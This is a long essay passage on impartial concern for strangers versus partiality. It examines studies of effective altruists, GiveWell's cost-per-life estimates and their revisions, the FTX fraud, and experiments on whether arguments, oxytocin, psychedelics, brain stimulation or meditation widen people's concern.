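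Ratings of moral concern do not measure love, however. Someone who believes that his mother's welfare matters no more than anyone else's may give her a lower rating on principle and still visit her every week. Singer is an example. McManus and colleagues recall that when his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his own arguments justified, and said that "it is different when it's your mother". His answers to a questionnaire about his principles would have understated how well he treated her. Law and colleagues also collected data on the quality of participants' close relationships, intended for a separate article. Those data would be a better test than ratings of moral concern.

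The ratings also don't show that effective altruism made anyone care less about family. A movement that tells people to help strangers may attract people who were already less attached to their families. The effective altruists were mostly men and the donors mostly women, which might account for some of the difference between the two groups. The effective altruists in the sample may also not be typical of the movement, because the researchers found them through social media and online forums and excluded 87 of 206 for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address with another respondent.

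### Harm and loyalty

The two groups also differed in how accepting they were of instrumental harm. Donors were no more accepting of it than the public, but effective altruists scored 0.96 standard deviations above the public and 1.18 above donors. If scores follow a bell curve, the average effective altruist was more accepting of such harm than about 83 per cent of the public.

This was an exploratory finding, and it surprised the researchers because effective altruism's founding texts reject instrumental harm. The researchers suggest that some respondents may have been showing their allegiance to consequentialism without being prepared to act on it. The result fits Kahane and colleagues' finding that moral philosophers who approve of impartial beneficence also tend to approve of instrumental harm. Someone who reaches impartiality through a theory may accept the theory's other conclusions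 too, whereas a donor who decides without much moral reasoning has no theory to be consistent with.

If concern for strangers competes with attachment to particular people, loyal people should be less impartial. Law and colleagues found this for loyalty to family. Effective altruists who put more moral value on family loyalty were less supportive of helping people regardless of distance, and gave less often to the more effective cause when they had to choose between two. Members of the public who valued it more also thought less well of people who helped distant strangers instead of doing less good for someone close. The evidence was weaker among donors, who showed only a non-significant tendency to volunteer less if they valued family loyalty more.

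By contrast, people in all three samples who valued loyalty to their group more were also more supportive of helping others regardless of distance. Donors valued group loyalty more than either the public or effective altruists did. The researchers had expected group loyalty to make people more parochial. They suggest that altruists may think of their group as humanity, or everyone in need, but they did not ask which group people had in mind. People who take one kind of commitment seriously may also tend to take others seriously.

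The findings about the two kinds of loyalty conflict less than they seem to. The researchers tested seven moral values together, so the result for group loyalty compares people who have the same scores for family loyalty and the other five values. Devotion to a cause or a community may draw people out of the household, while devotion to relatives keeps them in it. But a person who values family loyalty may simply think that a sister should come before a stranger. Her lower impartiality score would then reflect that same opinion, and would not be evidence that loving her sister has left her with less concern for other people.

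### Following people as they change

Every study described here compares people who already differ, but the claim that impartiality erodes close relationships is about change. To test it, researchers would have to measure a person's relationships before she became more impartial and keep measuring them afterwards. They should ask several friends and relatives how fond of her they are, and record how much time and money she gives each of them. The group should include some people she would not have chosen for the study, and researchers should keep asking those she loses touch with, since they are the most likely to have felt neglected. Measuring everyone's values at the start would also show whether impartial people choose partners with similar values or make their partners' values more like their own.

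Researchers could test whether helping strangers reduces affection within families by comparing the families of people who give a kidney to a stranger with the families of volunteers who fail the medical tests. Both groups of volunteers would have had similar motives, so any difference that developed would probably come from the donation itself. The researchers would need about 390 pairs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of affection as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. Recruiting enough donors would take years because so few people give a kidney to a stranger.

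That comparison would still not show how becoming more impartial affects a family, because both groups would already have been willing to give a kidney to a stranger when the study began. Researchers would learn more by randomly assigning ordinary people to a programme meant to widen their concern, checking that it had done so, and asking their families and friends a year or two later whether they felt less cared for.

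## What happened when effective altruists cultivated impartial beneficence

Effective altruism is the largest recent attempt to strengthen impartial beneficence through argument, public pledges and the company of like-minded people. The movement took shape in Oxford around 2009, when Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, and its history is now long enough to judge. Because its members chose to join and were not randomly assigned, it is much easier to find out what they have done than whether the movement changed them.

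### Pledges, estimates and careers

The best-known practice is the pledge. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* explains that members publicly promise to give at least 10 per cent of their income, until they retire, to the organisations they think can use it best. People who are unsure can try any percentage for between six months and five years. Twenty-two people have promised to give away everything above an allowance they set for themselves.

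Ten per cent is far less than Singer asked for in 1971. A woman who earns $60,000 keeps the pledge by giving $6,000, although giving another $6,000 would do nearly as much good. She may spend the remaining $54,000 on her brother's rent or a piano.

Members also try to calculate how much good a donation does. Many rely on GiveWell, an American charity evaluator founded in 2007 by two former hedge fund analysts. Suppose a charity pays mothers to bring their babies to a clinic for vaccination, and each baby it enrols costs 20 dollars. If one baby in seven would otherwise have gone unvaccinated, each extra vaccination costs 140 dollars. If one extra vaccination in 31 prevents a death, saving a life costs 4,340 dollars. This simplified calculation comes close to the estimate in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* for a real programme of this kind in Nigeria. The table gives GiveWell's estimates for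 the four charities it recommends most highly, based on funding from 2022 to 2024.

| Programme | Cost of one unit | Cost per life saved | Units per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | 1,750 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 | 570 |
| Payments for vaccination | $146 per infant vaccinated | $4,500 | 31 |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | 920 |

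The woman's 3,000 dollars would not quite save one life at these prices. Such estimates counteract the weakness of sympathy that Persson and Savulescu complained of, because comparing costs per life makes donors pay attention to how many people need help.

Effective altruists apply the same approach to careers and causes. 80,000 Hours, a career advice service, asks people to consider where their work would do the most good. For some years it was known for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. Effective altruists rank causes by how much harm a problem does, how few resources already go to it, and how easily more resources would reduce it. A donor who follows this method may have to stop supporting a cause she loves.

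### What the money has done

Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* reports that 11,476 people have taken the 10 per cent pledge, and that 396 million dollars has been given through full and trial pledges. About 1,100 people took the full pledge in 2025. But according to Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026), the organisation can see the giving of only about 30 per cent of pledgers, so the number of pledgers does not show how many people are giving what they promised. It has weak evidence that many of the others are not keeping their pledge, and even weaker evidence that many give without recording it.

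GiveWell moves much more money. It raised $616 million in the year to January 2026 and directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save about 86,000 lives, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. The Life You Can Save, which grew out of Singer's book of that name, reports in its *2025 annual report* that it moved $24 million. These totals overlap because the organisations recommend some of the same charities.

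The 86,000 lives are a forecast, and GiveWell has begun checking the accuracy of its forecasts. *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) re-examines two grants in Nigeria. GiveWell had expected 17 million dollars for vaccination payments to prevent 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, because enrolling each child cost half as much as predicted. It had expected vitamin A supplements to prevent 2,200 deaths and now estimates about 450, because fewer children were deficient in the vitamin than it had thought and more would have received supplements anyway. Dividing spending by the new estimates gives roughly 2,200 dollars per death prevented for the vaccination payments and 12,000 for the supplements.

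Even these revised numbers are estimates, and GiveWell corrected the page within two weeks because of a calculation error. A later check on a grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found it about as cost-effective as expected. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a GiveWell researcher calls the estimates behind its grants "pretty noisy". A donor should therefore not put much trust in the difference between 3,500 and 5,500 dollars. But even 12,000 dollars is a low price for saving a child's life, so errors of this size don't undermine the case for giving.

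Outside checks are scarcer. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* examined GiveWell's work on three grants or programmes and judged its standards high. Researchers spent about 20 working days on each organisation. Giving What We Can belongs to the same movement and already recommended GiveWell's funds, so the review was not fully independent. The many studies of nets and malaria medicine are better evidence that the programmes work, because their results do not depend on anyone's view of effective altruism.

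### The cost to members

Zohny's Beneficent ruined her life by giving too much. Some effective altruists have come close enough to doing the same to recognise the danger. Julia Wise, who spent years supporting members at the Centre for Effective Altruism, has written about crying over the price of a candy apple when she was younger, because the money could have helped someone in desperate need. She later advised people to choose a level of giving they could keep up cheerfully.

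In her essay *You Have More Than One Goal, and That's Fine*, Wise applies cost-effectiveness only to the money she sets aside for improving the world. When she gives to a friend's fundraiser, she does it for the friend. Railton recommended something close to this, but Wise doesn't claim that each of her goals must serve the general good. On Wise's advice, the woman could pay her brother's rent from one budget and fund eye operations from another, though she would still have to decide how large each budget should be.

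Reliable figures on burnout are hard to find, partly because surveys of a movement miss the people who have left it. In 2018 Joey Savoie, who founded a charity incubator, published an informal count of committed effective altruists he had known. Roughly half had drifted away within five years. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people stop keeping the pledge faster than previously estimated, but those who continue give more over time. Neither finding shows why people leave or stop giving. They may be exhausted, but they may also have lost a job, had a child or changed their minds.

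### FTX

The movement's worst failure began with its career advice. MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student interested in animal welfare, and suggested that he could do more good by earning money to give away. Bankman-Fried became a trader and then founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

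The most direct evidence that "greater good" reasoning contributed to the fraud came from Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister trading firm and pleaded guilty. She testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit that outlook. Ellison and Nishad Singh, another senior colleague who pleaded guilty, had also been effective altruists, so the fraud cannot be attributed to just one man who happened to join the movement.

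Bankman-Fried had also described an unusual attitude to risk. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, and Bankman-Fried was willing to take it repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), so ten rounds raise it by 22 per cent, but the chance that the world survives all ten is only about 0.1 per cent (0.51¹⁰).

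A person can care equally about everyone and still refuse that bet, because impartiality concerns whose good counts, not how much risk to take with it. Impartiality doesn't permit theft either. Bankman-Fried's conduct was instrumental harm. Ordinary people's impartial beneficence scores barely predict their acceptance of such harm, though Law and colleagues found that effective altruists were more accepting of it than the public. The fraud is therefore a stronger argument against teaching impartial beneficence as part of a theory in which only results matter than against caring about strangers.

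It is also unclear how far Bankman-Fried believed what he preached. In messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper after the collapse, he agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, although he later disputed how people interpreted the messages. The judge concluded that he knew he was committing crimes and wrongly bet that he would not be caught. MacAskill has argued that white-collar criminals seldom weigh costs and benefits carefully before they start, so a mistaken calculation about the greater good may not explain the fraud.

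Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed several of the movement's main organisations, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz found no evidence that the charity's staff or trustees had known about the fraud. But *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned leading effective altruists years earlier that he was dishonest. Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, surveyed members after the collapse and found that most still trusted the movement's organisations, but over 30 per cent had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures.

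Before FTX collapsed, the Centre for Effective Altruism had asked members in its guiding principles to be honest and trustworthy, and MacAskill had written that calculations which seem to justify harming people for a good result are almost never correct in practice. These rules were sound, but the honesty rule rests on the claim that trust is essential to doing good. Someone who thinks they have found a profitable exception may not feel bound by a rule defended that way. People who regard theft as wrong in itself have a firmer reason not to look for exceptions.

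### Who decides

The economist Angus Deaton objects that outside money can weaken the bond between poor people and their governments, because a state that gets its clinics from foreign donors has less need to answer to its citizens. The philosopher Leif Wenar complained in *Wired* in 2024 that charity evaluators pay too little attention to the harm aid can do, and that the people harmed have no power over those making the decisions. Noddings likewise objected that people who help at a distance don't get the recipient's response, which in this case is missing because nobody has asked for it.

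GiveWell's reviews partly support the critics. In both cases it found that it had "underinvested in speaking directly with local stakeholders", and it now holds more such conversations. By stakeholders it meant government officials and experts, not the mothers whose babies receive the vaccines. Helen Keller Intl, the charity behind the vitamin A programme, left two Nigerian states soon after starting work there because GiveWell's new estimates for them fell below its funding threshold. Coverage later fell, and the lack of a plan to hand the work over to local governments may have contributed.

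GiveWell paid for a survey that asked poor people in Kenya and Ghana how they compare saving lives with raising incomes. In 2020 it gave their answers 30 per cent of the weight in its valuations and donors' answers 60 per cent. People like those receiving help therefore had half as much say as those paying for it. Impartial beneficence means counting everyone's good equally, and a donor could largely do that while giving people a very unequal say in what is good for them.

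### The turn to the long term

Bankman-Fried's foundation had given much of its money to reducing risks to humanity's long-term future, and many leading effective altruists had already shifted their focus toward those risks. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced it would concentrate on risks from advanced AI. Some members welcomed the change because they think future people count as much as people alive today. Others had joined to fight malaria and thought the movement was abandoning people whose suffering was certain for the sake of speculation.

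Effective altruists still give substantial sums to global health. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and one of the movement's largest funders, gave 350 million dollars to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022, then cut this to about 100 million a year after its assets fell in value. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announced an increase, on top of more than 1 billion dollars committed earlier. Individual donors provided 84 per cent of what GiveWell raised in its record year.

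The dispute is also practical, because however much future people count, it is harder to check whether donations help them. GiveWell could discover within a few years that it had overestimated a grant's effect fivefold. Someone who pays for research to prevent a catastrophe in 2100 cannot check her estimate that way, and could be wrong for the rest of her life without finding out.

### Does argument change what people do?

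A randomised experiment can separate the effect of an argument from the character of the people it attracts. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,332 students in large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes in discussion. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

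The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least 4.99 dollars, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. In a follow-up the next year, the share fell from 51 to 42 per cent among students who studied the topic, but the researchers did not assign the comparison group at random in this study. Both studies tracked purchases for weeks rather than years, and neither shows whether the argument persuaded the students or their classmates influenced them.

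Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante found a longer-lasting effect when they randomly assigned students to hear a 50-minute talk about how meat affects health and the climate. The talk cut meat purchases by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of fading after three years. But a student could respond to it solely out of concern for her own health.

Arguments for giving have also increased donations in an experiment. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest to find the argument that would get people to donate the most from a possible 10-dollar bonus. The winners, Matthew Lindauer and Singer, wrote about trachoma, an infection that blinds people unless they get a cheap treatment. They pointed out that most parents would pay 25,000 dollars or more to save their own child's sight, while 25 dollars could save someone else's. They argued that a poor child's suffering must matter more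 than a thousandth as much. People who read this argument gave 3.98 dollars on average, compared with 2.58 for people who read something unrelated.

Accepting the winning argument requires giving up almost no partiality. A father can accept it and still value his own child several hundred times as highly as a stranger's. The woman in the earlier example already weights her family only sixteen times as heavily, so accepting it would not commit her to anything that her own weights don't already. The experiment also measured only a single decision about a small windfall, made minutes after reading. It shows that argument can increase a one-time gift by 1.40 dollars, but not that argument can lead people to give a tenth of their income for forty years.

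### What the movement can take credit for

*Who gives?* (Wilks, McCurdy and Bloom, 2023) compared people who had taken the pledge with others from the same countries, 536 participants in all. Pledgers had moral concern for a wider range of beings, enjoyed hard thinking more, and scored higher on both parts of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Like kidney donors, they were better at recognising frightened faces. It remained unclear whether they had more empathy or compassion.

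A promise to donate is unlikely to teach anyone to recognise fear, so that difference probably existed before the pledge. The others could have come before or after it. Matching people by country also leaves many other differences between them, and PsyPost's *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity are more morally expansive and open-minded* notes that the researchers did not measure income. A well-paid graduate may find both hard thinking and giving away a tenth of her salary easier than a cleaner does.

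Giving What We Can claims credit for only part of what its members give. Whitfield, one of its researchers, reports that an earlier evaluation attributed 33 per cent of pledge donations to the organisation, based on a survey of pledgers. In its evaluation for 2025, the organisation expects the average new pledger to donate about 100,000 dollars over a lifetime and credits itself with 15,000 of this, after discounting for time, for the quality of the charities and for what people would have given anyway. On that basis, it caused 16 million dollars in donations in 2025 and cost its funders 2.3 million. At GiveWell's price for mosquito nets, 16 million dollars would save about 2,900 lives, though some of the money goes to other causes.

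These estimates depend on people's guesses about what they would have done without the pledge, and those guesses may be wrong in either direction. A pledger who is fond of the movement may give it too much credit, but the movement may also influence people who never sign. *EA Survey 2018 Series* found a peak in the distribution of giving at 10 per cent of income even among effective altruists who had not taken the pledge, although tithing made that figure popular long before 2009.

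A defender can fairly conclude that the movement has improved conduct, since many people are alive because of it if even a third of the giving would not otherwise have happened. But this doesn't show that members have better motives or characters than before. A critic can reply that the movement mostly gathers people who were already unusually impartial, and that it gave some of them a theory that made harming others easier to excuse. The second claim is also unproven, since they may have accepted such a theory before they joined. Law and colleagues complicate both positions with their finding that effective altruists who endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly did not give more to effective causes.

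For a fair comparison, researchers could take a large group of people who have shown some interest in giving and invite a random half to take the pledge. The uninvited half would then include people just as likely to join if invited. Suppose 5 per cent of the invited half pledge and give 12 per cent of their income, while the uninvited half give an average of 3.7 per cent. Comparing pledgers with the uninvited would suggest that the pledge raises giving by 8.3 percentage points. But if the whole invited half averages 3.85 per cent, the invitation added only 0.15 points. If it changed only those who pledged, their giving rose by 3 points (0.15 ÷ 0.05), and they would have given 9 per cent anyway. Researchers could use the same design to test whether pledging changes how people treat their families or how willing they are to excuse harm, provided they question everyone they invited, including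 those who sign and then give up.

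## Whether drugs, brain stimulation or training widen concern

Arguments and pledges work mainly through people's beliefs. Researchers have also tried to change social feelings more directly, with hormones, drugs, electric currents and meditation. Most of their experiments test whether people become kinder to somebody, but impartial beneficence also depends on who receives the kindness. Someone who gives more to their own team may care no more about outsiders than before. An effect that wears off within hours also hasn't changed the person's character.

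### Oxytocin and the in-group

The body releases the hormone oxytocin during childbirth and in response to touch. Experimenters usually have volunteers spray 24 international units of it, or a placebo, into their noses and begin testing them within the hour.

In 2010 the Dutch psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave oxytocin to some of the men in a game between two groups of three. Each man had ten euros. He could keep each euro, put it in a pool that paid 50 cents to everyone in his own group, or put it in a second pool that paid the same but also took 50 cents from each rival. Men on oxytocin put more into the first pool but no more into the second. Their teammates were strangers too, so in a sense the hormone made them kinder to strangers. But they had no way to help the other group, so the game could not have detected wider concern.

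In *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), De Dreu's group reported five more experiments on men. The experiments tested how favourably the men viewed their own group and another, how far they credited each with uniquely human emotions, and whether they would sacrifice one person, from either group, to save several. Oxytocin increased favouritism towards the men's own group and, to a lesser extent, made them disparage outsiders. The men were not asked to give up anything for an outsider in any of these experiments.

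Later findings on oxytocin conflict. One review, *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, concludes that it makes people like their own group more without changing how they feel about outsiders. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* cites one experiment in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both the person's own group and outsiders when the groups were not competing.

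*Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues, 2024) included women, whom earlier studies had mostly left out. In the study, 204 Israeli students played 30 rounds of a game in which pairs competed for a bonus. Men whose testosterone rose were more willing to pay to help their pair win, but oxytocin greatly weakened this link. In women, oxytocin's effects did not depend on testosterone. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and the sample was too small to detect subtle effects of this kind.

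### Trust and replication

Oxytocin became famous for increasing trust after a 2005 experiment. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* reports that a 2015 review counted six failures to replicate the result, and that a large preregistered study in 2020, co-written by the original's senior author, found no general effect. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) twice repeated another experiment, in which volunteers could seal an envelope of confidential information or leave it open. The first envelope experiment had found one of the largest effects of oxytocin on any behaviour. The replications ruled out a large effect but not a small one.

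The 2020 study did contain a hint that oxytocin increases trust in men who seldom trust others. The researchers had not expected this, and they advised caution in the University of Antwerp's *What makes us trust another person?* Some of them then tested it with other colleagues in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, August 2026). They registered their prediction and recruited 359 such men. Each took one dose and played one round with an anonymous stranger for real money. Oxytocin increased the amount they entrusted to the stranger by about 15 per cent.

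This is better evidence than most oxytocin research offers, but it concerns trust rather than generosity. A man who sends money in a trust game may be hoping to get more back. Ernst Fehr, one of the researchers, suggested to the University of Zurich that the hormone may raise men's expectation that others will cooperate or reduce their fear of being cheated. Either effect could lead men to send more money without caring more about the stranger.

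A more direct test used the social discounting task that psychologists had given to kidney donors. In *A matter of distance*, Strang, Gerhardt and colleagues (2017) had 132 men divide sums of 13 to 17 euros between themselves and people at eight social distances, from the person closest to them to a stranger. One decision, picked at random, determined real payments. Oxytocin had no significant overall effect on how much the men gave.

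Strang and colleagues found that among men given oxytocin, the more empathic were more generous to people close to them (a correlation of 0.28, against 0.02 on placebo). But with about 65 men in each group, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Even if the finding is sound, it concerns generosity to friends and family, so it doesn't show that oxytocin widens concern.

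Other researchers have found that oxytocin's effects depend on personal history. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men’s generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, describes a study in which oxytocin increased donations by adults who had suffered more adversity as children. Such results need retesting before anyone relies on them, because a researcher who checks five unrelated traits at the usual 5 per cent threshold has a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of finding at least one "effect" of a spray that does nothing.

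### Oxytocin and refugees

The best evidence that oxytocin can increase giving to outsiders comes from a German study of donations to refugees. In *Oxytocin-enforced norm compliance reduces xenophobic outgroup rejection*, Nina Marsh and colleagues (2017) gave 183 white participants descriptions of people in need, half of them refugees and half locals. Participants with little hostility to foreigners already favoured refugees, and oxytocin increased what they gave, but it did not do so for participants with more xenophobic attitudes.

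In a third experiment, the researchers also showed participants how much their peers had given in each case. Neuroscience News' *Oxytocin and Social Norms Reduce Xenophobia* reports that, among people with negative attitudes to migrants, those who received both oxytocin and this information gave up to 74 per cent more to refugees than in the previous round. Their donations rose to nearly half of what people who welcomed refugees gave.

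So oxytocin may help people follow a generous example, even when the recipients are outsiders they dislike. But it may have done so by strengthening conformity, in which case it might have made participants less generous if their peers had given refugees nothing. The donations also came soon after a single dose, and the effect may not last without the example. The review *Loneliness and social conformity* mentions a finding that oxytocin increased immediate compliance with social norms but reduced how far people made those norms their own.

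### Serotonin, MDMA and psychedelics

In a 2010 experiment, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single 30-milligram dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin. The volunteers became more likely to say it was wrong to kill one person to save several, at least when the killing was vivid and personal. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in a game where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses.

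Neither result shows wider concern. The first is about instrumental harm, which research using the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale found to be only weakly related to impartial beneficence in most people. In the game, a volunteer who accepted an unfair offer spared an anonymous stranger a loss but also made money. The experiment tested people only while the drug was active.

MDMA (ecstasy) greatly increases emotional empathy, but apparently toward friends and not strangers, according to a controlled study cited in *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (Ahlskog, 2017). Ahlskog, a political scientist, is more hopeful about psychedelics because they weaken people's sense of being separate from the rest of the world. LSD made volunteers share more in a money-dividing task, at least while under its influence.

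Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, has the longest-lasting reported effects of these drugs. In studies that Ahlskog cites, volunteers who took it under supervision reported becoming more altruistic and less judgmental, and still did so 14 months later. But these were self-reports, made after what many considered one of the most meaningful experiences of their lives. All 36 volunteers in the original trial eventually received the drug, so there was no untreated group for comparison at 14 months. A person who says she has become more altruistic may mean, for example, that she is more patient with her husband, and the evidence does not show that psilocybin led anyone to give more to distant strangers.

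### Brain stimulation

In 2016 Alexander Soutschek and colleagues sent magnetic pulses through volunteers' scalps to disrupt a brain region behind the right ear that helps people look beyond their own perspective. The volunteers then placed less value on rewards for other people. This suggests that the region supports generosity, but not that stimulating it would make anyone more generous than usual.

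In an experiment published in 2026, Jie Hu, Christian Ruff and colleagues passed a weak alternating current through the scalps of 44 volunteers to synchronise frontal and parietal regions of the brain while the volunteers divided money with an anonymous partner. The stimulation slightly increased the amount they gave. Because the partner was anonymous, the experiment could not show whether they would also have given more to a rival or a foreigner. It also could not show whether the effect would have lasted after the stimulation ended.

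### Meditation and compassion training

Training takes longer than a nasal spray, but its effects might also last longer. Ahlskog describes two experiments in which people who had practised mindfulness, for eight weeks with a teacher or three weeks with an app, were more likely to give up their chair to a stranger who needed it, played by an actor. This is real help for a stranger, but it takes little effort and the stranger is physically present.

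The ReSource project, led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer, trained about 300 adults in Germany over nine months. Separate three-month modules covered attention, compassion and gratitude, and understanding other people's thoughts. The compassion module increased generosity to anonymous strangers and charities, while the others had no comparable effect. This result is more relevant than any from the drug studies because the recipients were not friends or teammates. However, the researchers measured the change soon after training, and participants never had to choose between helping a stranger and helping a relative.

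Many studies of meditation also have weak controls. When Ute Kreplin and colleagues pooled the randomised trials in 2018, they found that meditation increased compassion only if one of the study's authors had taught the course or if the comparison group had only been on a waiting list. People who volunteer for months of compassion training know what it is supposed to do, and may give more for that reason when a researcher asks them to donate.

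### Whether altruism brings exclusion with it

The oxytocin findings bear on a dispute about evolution. Many researchers think that generosity within groups and hostility between them evolved together, because groups of altruists won their fights with other groups. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, trace the idea back to Darwin. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, as quoted by Persson and Savulescu, call altruism and exclusivism "two sides of the same adaptive coin" and therefore warn that a drug that strengthened the biological basis of altruism might also make people more hostile to outsiders.

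Buchanan and Powell think people turn against outsiders when they grow up among signs of danger, such as disease, scarcity and violence. They compare this hostility to the armour of certain water fleas, which grow it only if they detect signs of predators. Buchanan and Powell would therefore rather make societies safer and richer than give people drugs.

Persson and Savulescu reply that even if altruism could not have arisen without conflict, it may survive in peacetime, just as a water flea keeps its armour after the predators have gone. They expect peaceful groups to start trading, and altruism then to spread to outsiders because of what those outsiders contribute.

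This shows that altruism and hostility can each occur without the other. But the explanation works only for outsiders who have something to offer. The thirty children who need eye operations are not trading with the woman who could pay for them. Persson and Savulescu make much the same objection to Buchanan and Powell, arguing that when hostility ends, people may deal with outsiders for mutual advantage without valuing them for their own sake.

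Persson and Savulescu rely on imagination and reasoning to extend concern to people with nothing to offer. They think we can choose to imagine another person's pain, and that this usually makes us want to relieve it. Disgust, fear or ethnic contempt can stop us from trying, but argument can weaken them. They add that biomedical treatment might raise the level of threat needed to provoke hostility.

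The evidence does not clearly favour either side. If oxytocin increases favouritism without increasing dislike of outsiders, as the review of group conflict concluded, then strengthening one need not strengthen the other. But the 2011 experiments found slight increases in both. The refugee study shows that another influence can direct the hormone's effects towards outsiders, as Persson and Savulescu would hope, though in that study the influence was the example of other donors rather than moral reasoning.

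### Whether utilitarians should want stronger altruism

A drug that provoked no hostility might still leave people caring mainly about those close to them. Karolina Kudlek's *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism* describes parents with enhanced altruism who prefer a slight gain for their own children to a massive gain for many others. Kudlek thinks direct utilitarians, who judge each act by its results, are therefore unlikely to support such enhancement. Indirect utilitarians may have good reason to accept it if stronger family feeling, such as devotion to a spouse, does more good in the long run.

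Kudlek also doubts that strengthening people's sense of justice, as Persson and Savulescu propose, would correct the bias. Most people's sense of justice is about rights and what people deserve. With a stronger sense of justice, someone who already thinks it unfair to sacrifice one person for many would probably think so more strongly, and might become less likely to do what a utilitarian recommends.

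Kudlek allows for exceptions. If a negligent mother takes a drug and starts looking after her children, a utilitarian should be pleased, even though the mother has become no more impartial. This example weakens Kudlek's conclusion about direct utilitarians. They must also judge giving people the drug by its results, and it could do much good without making anybody think like a utilitarian. They should object only if other people lost more than the families gained, which depends on whether people gave up their own pleasures to care for their families or gave less to strangers.

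### Caring less about oneself

Ahlskog's proposal is meant to avoid that drawback. He describes a person dividing a limited amount of money, time or effort among herself, her family and friends, and everyone else, according to how strongly she cares about each. If she comes to care more about strangers, less is left for her family and friends, and vice versa. If she becomes less self-interested, both groups get more.

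The simplest version of the model works like the earlier example, in which a woman divides her money in proportion to her weights (1 for herself, 0.8 for her family and 0.05 for strangers). The table shows how she divides 3,000 dollars, and how the amounts change if she cares more about her family or has more to divide.

| Change | Self | Family | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,622 | $1,297 | $81 |
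| Family raised to 1.6 | $1,132 | $1,811 | $57 |
| Strangers raised to 0.2 | $1,500 | $1,200 | $300 |
| Self lowered to 0.5 | $1,111 | $1,778 | $111 |
| Self lowered to 0 | $0 | $2,824 | $176 |
| $4,000 to divide instead of $3,000 | $2,162 | $1,730 | $108 |

If a drug strengthened only her love for her family, strangers would get 24 dollars less, even if she felt no hostility towards them. Everyone could gain if she had more to divide, so Ahlskog also recommends cognitive enhancement, which he hopes would increase the mental effort people can devote to others. He admits that no one has directly tested whether it would.

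The proposal should reassure critics who worry about harm to the family, since nearly everything the woman stops spending on herself goes to her relatives. But even if she gave herself no weight, strangers would get only 176 dollars, much less than the 300 they get when she raises their weight to 0.2 and keeps half the money for herself. Ahlskog says that reducing self-interest would help everyone whom a wider circle of empathy would help. That is true in this version of the model, but most of them would gain much less than they would from wider empathy.

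Ahlskog's definition of moral enhancement also protects the family. A change counts only if it makes a person more likely to consider somebody's welfare without making her less likely to consider anyone else's. By that standard, a father who bought his daughter fewer toys and gave the savings to famine relief might not have improved, though many defenders of partiality would say he had. The definition does not protect a person's concern for her own welfare. Ahlskog acknowledges that less self-interest may be bad for the person who has it, and at the extreme becomes self-sacrifice. Hampton would add that giving one's own interests no weight is a moral failing.

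The evidence also does not show that self-interest changes. Ahlskog cites experiments in which people who felt awe, for example at grand scenery, had a diminished sense of self and then behaved more generously. He thinks meditation and psychedelics may work similarly, but grants that the effects of meditation might have another explanation. The model also assumes that people already care somewhat about others, since lowering s would help nobody if n and w were both zero. He therefore does not apply it to psychopaths.

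### What a convincing trial would look like

To show that a treatment makes people lastingly more impartial, researchers would have to compare several recipients in one experiment. Participants should divide real money among themselves, a relative, a stranger from their own country and a foreigner. In some choices they should keep nothing and divide the money between two of the others, which would distinguish greater impartiality from the general unselfishness that Ahlskog wants. Researchers should also vary how many people need help and how badly, since someone who gives the same amount to one blind child as to thirty is not responding to need.

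Researchers running the trial should take measurements before treatment and again a year after the last dose or lesson. They should register their predictions in advance, including any about people with particular traits. People can usually tell whether they have taken psilocybin, so the comparison group would need a drug with noticeable effects. All participants should say which drug they think they received. Relatives who do not know which treatment the participant received could report whether they feel less cared for.

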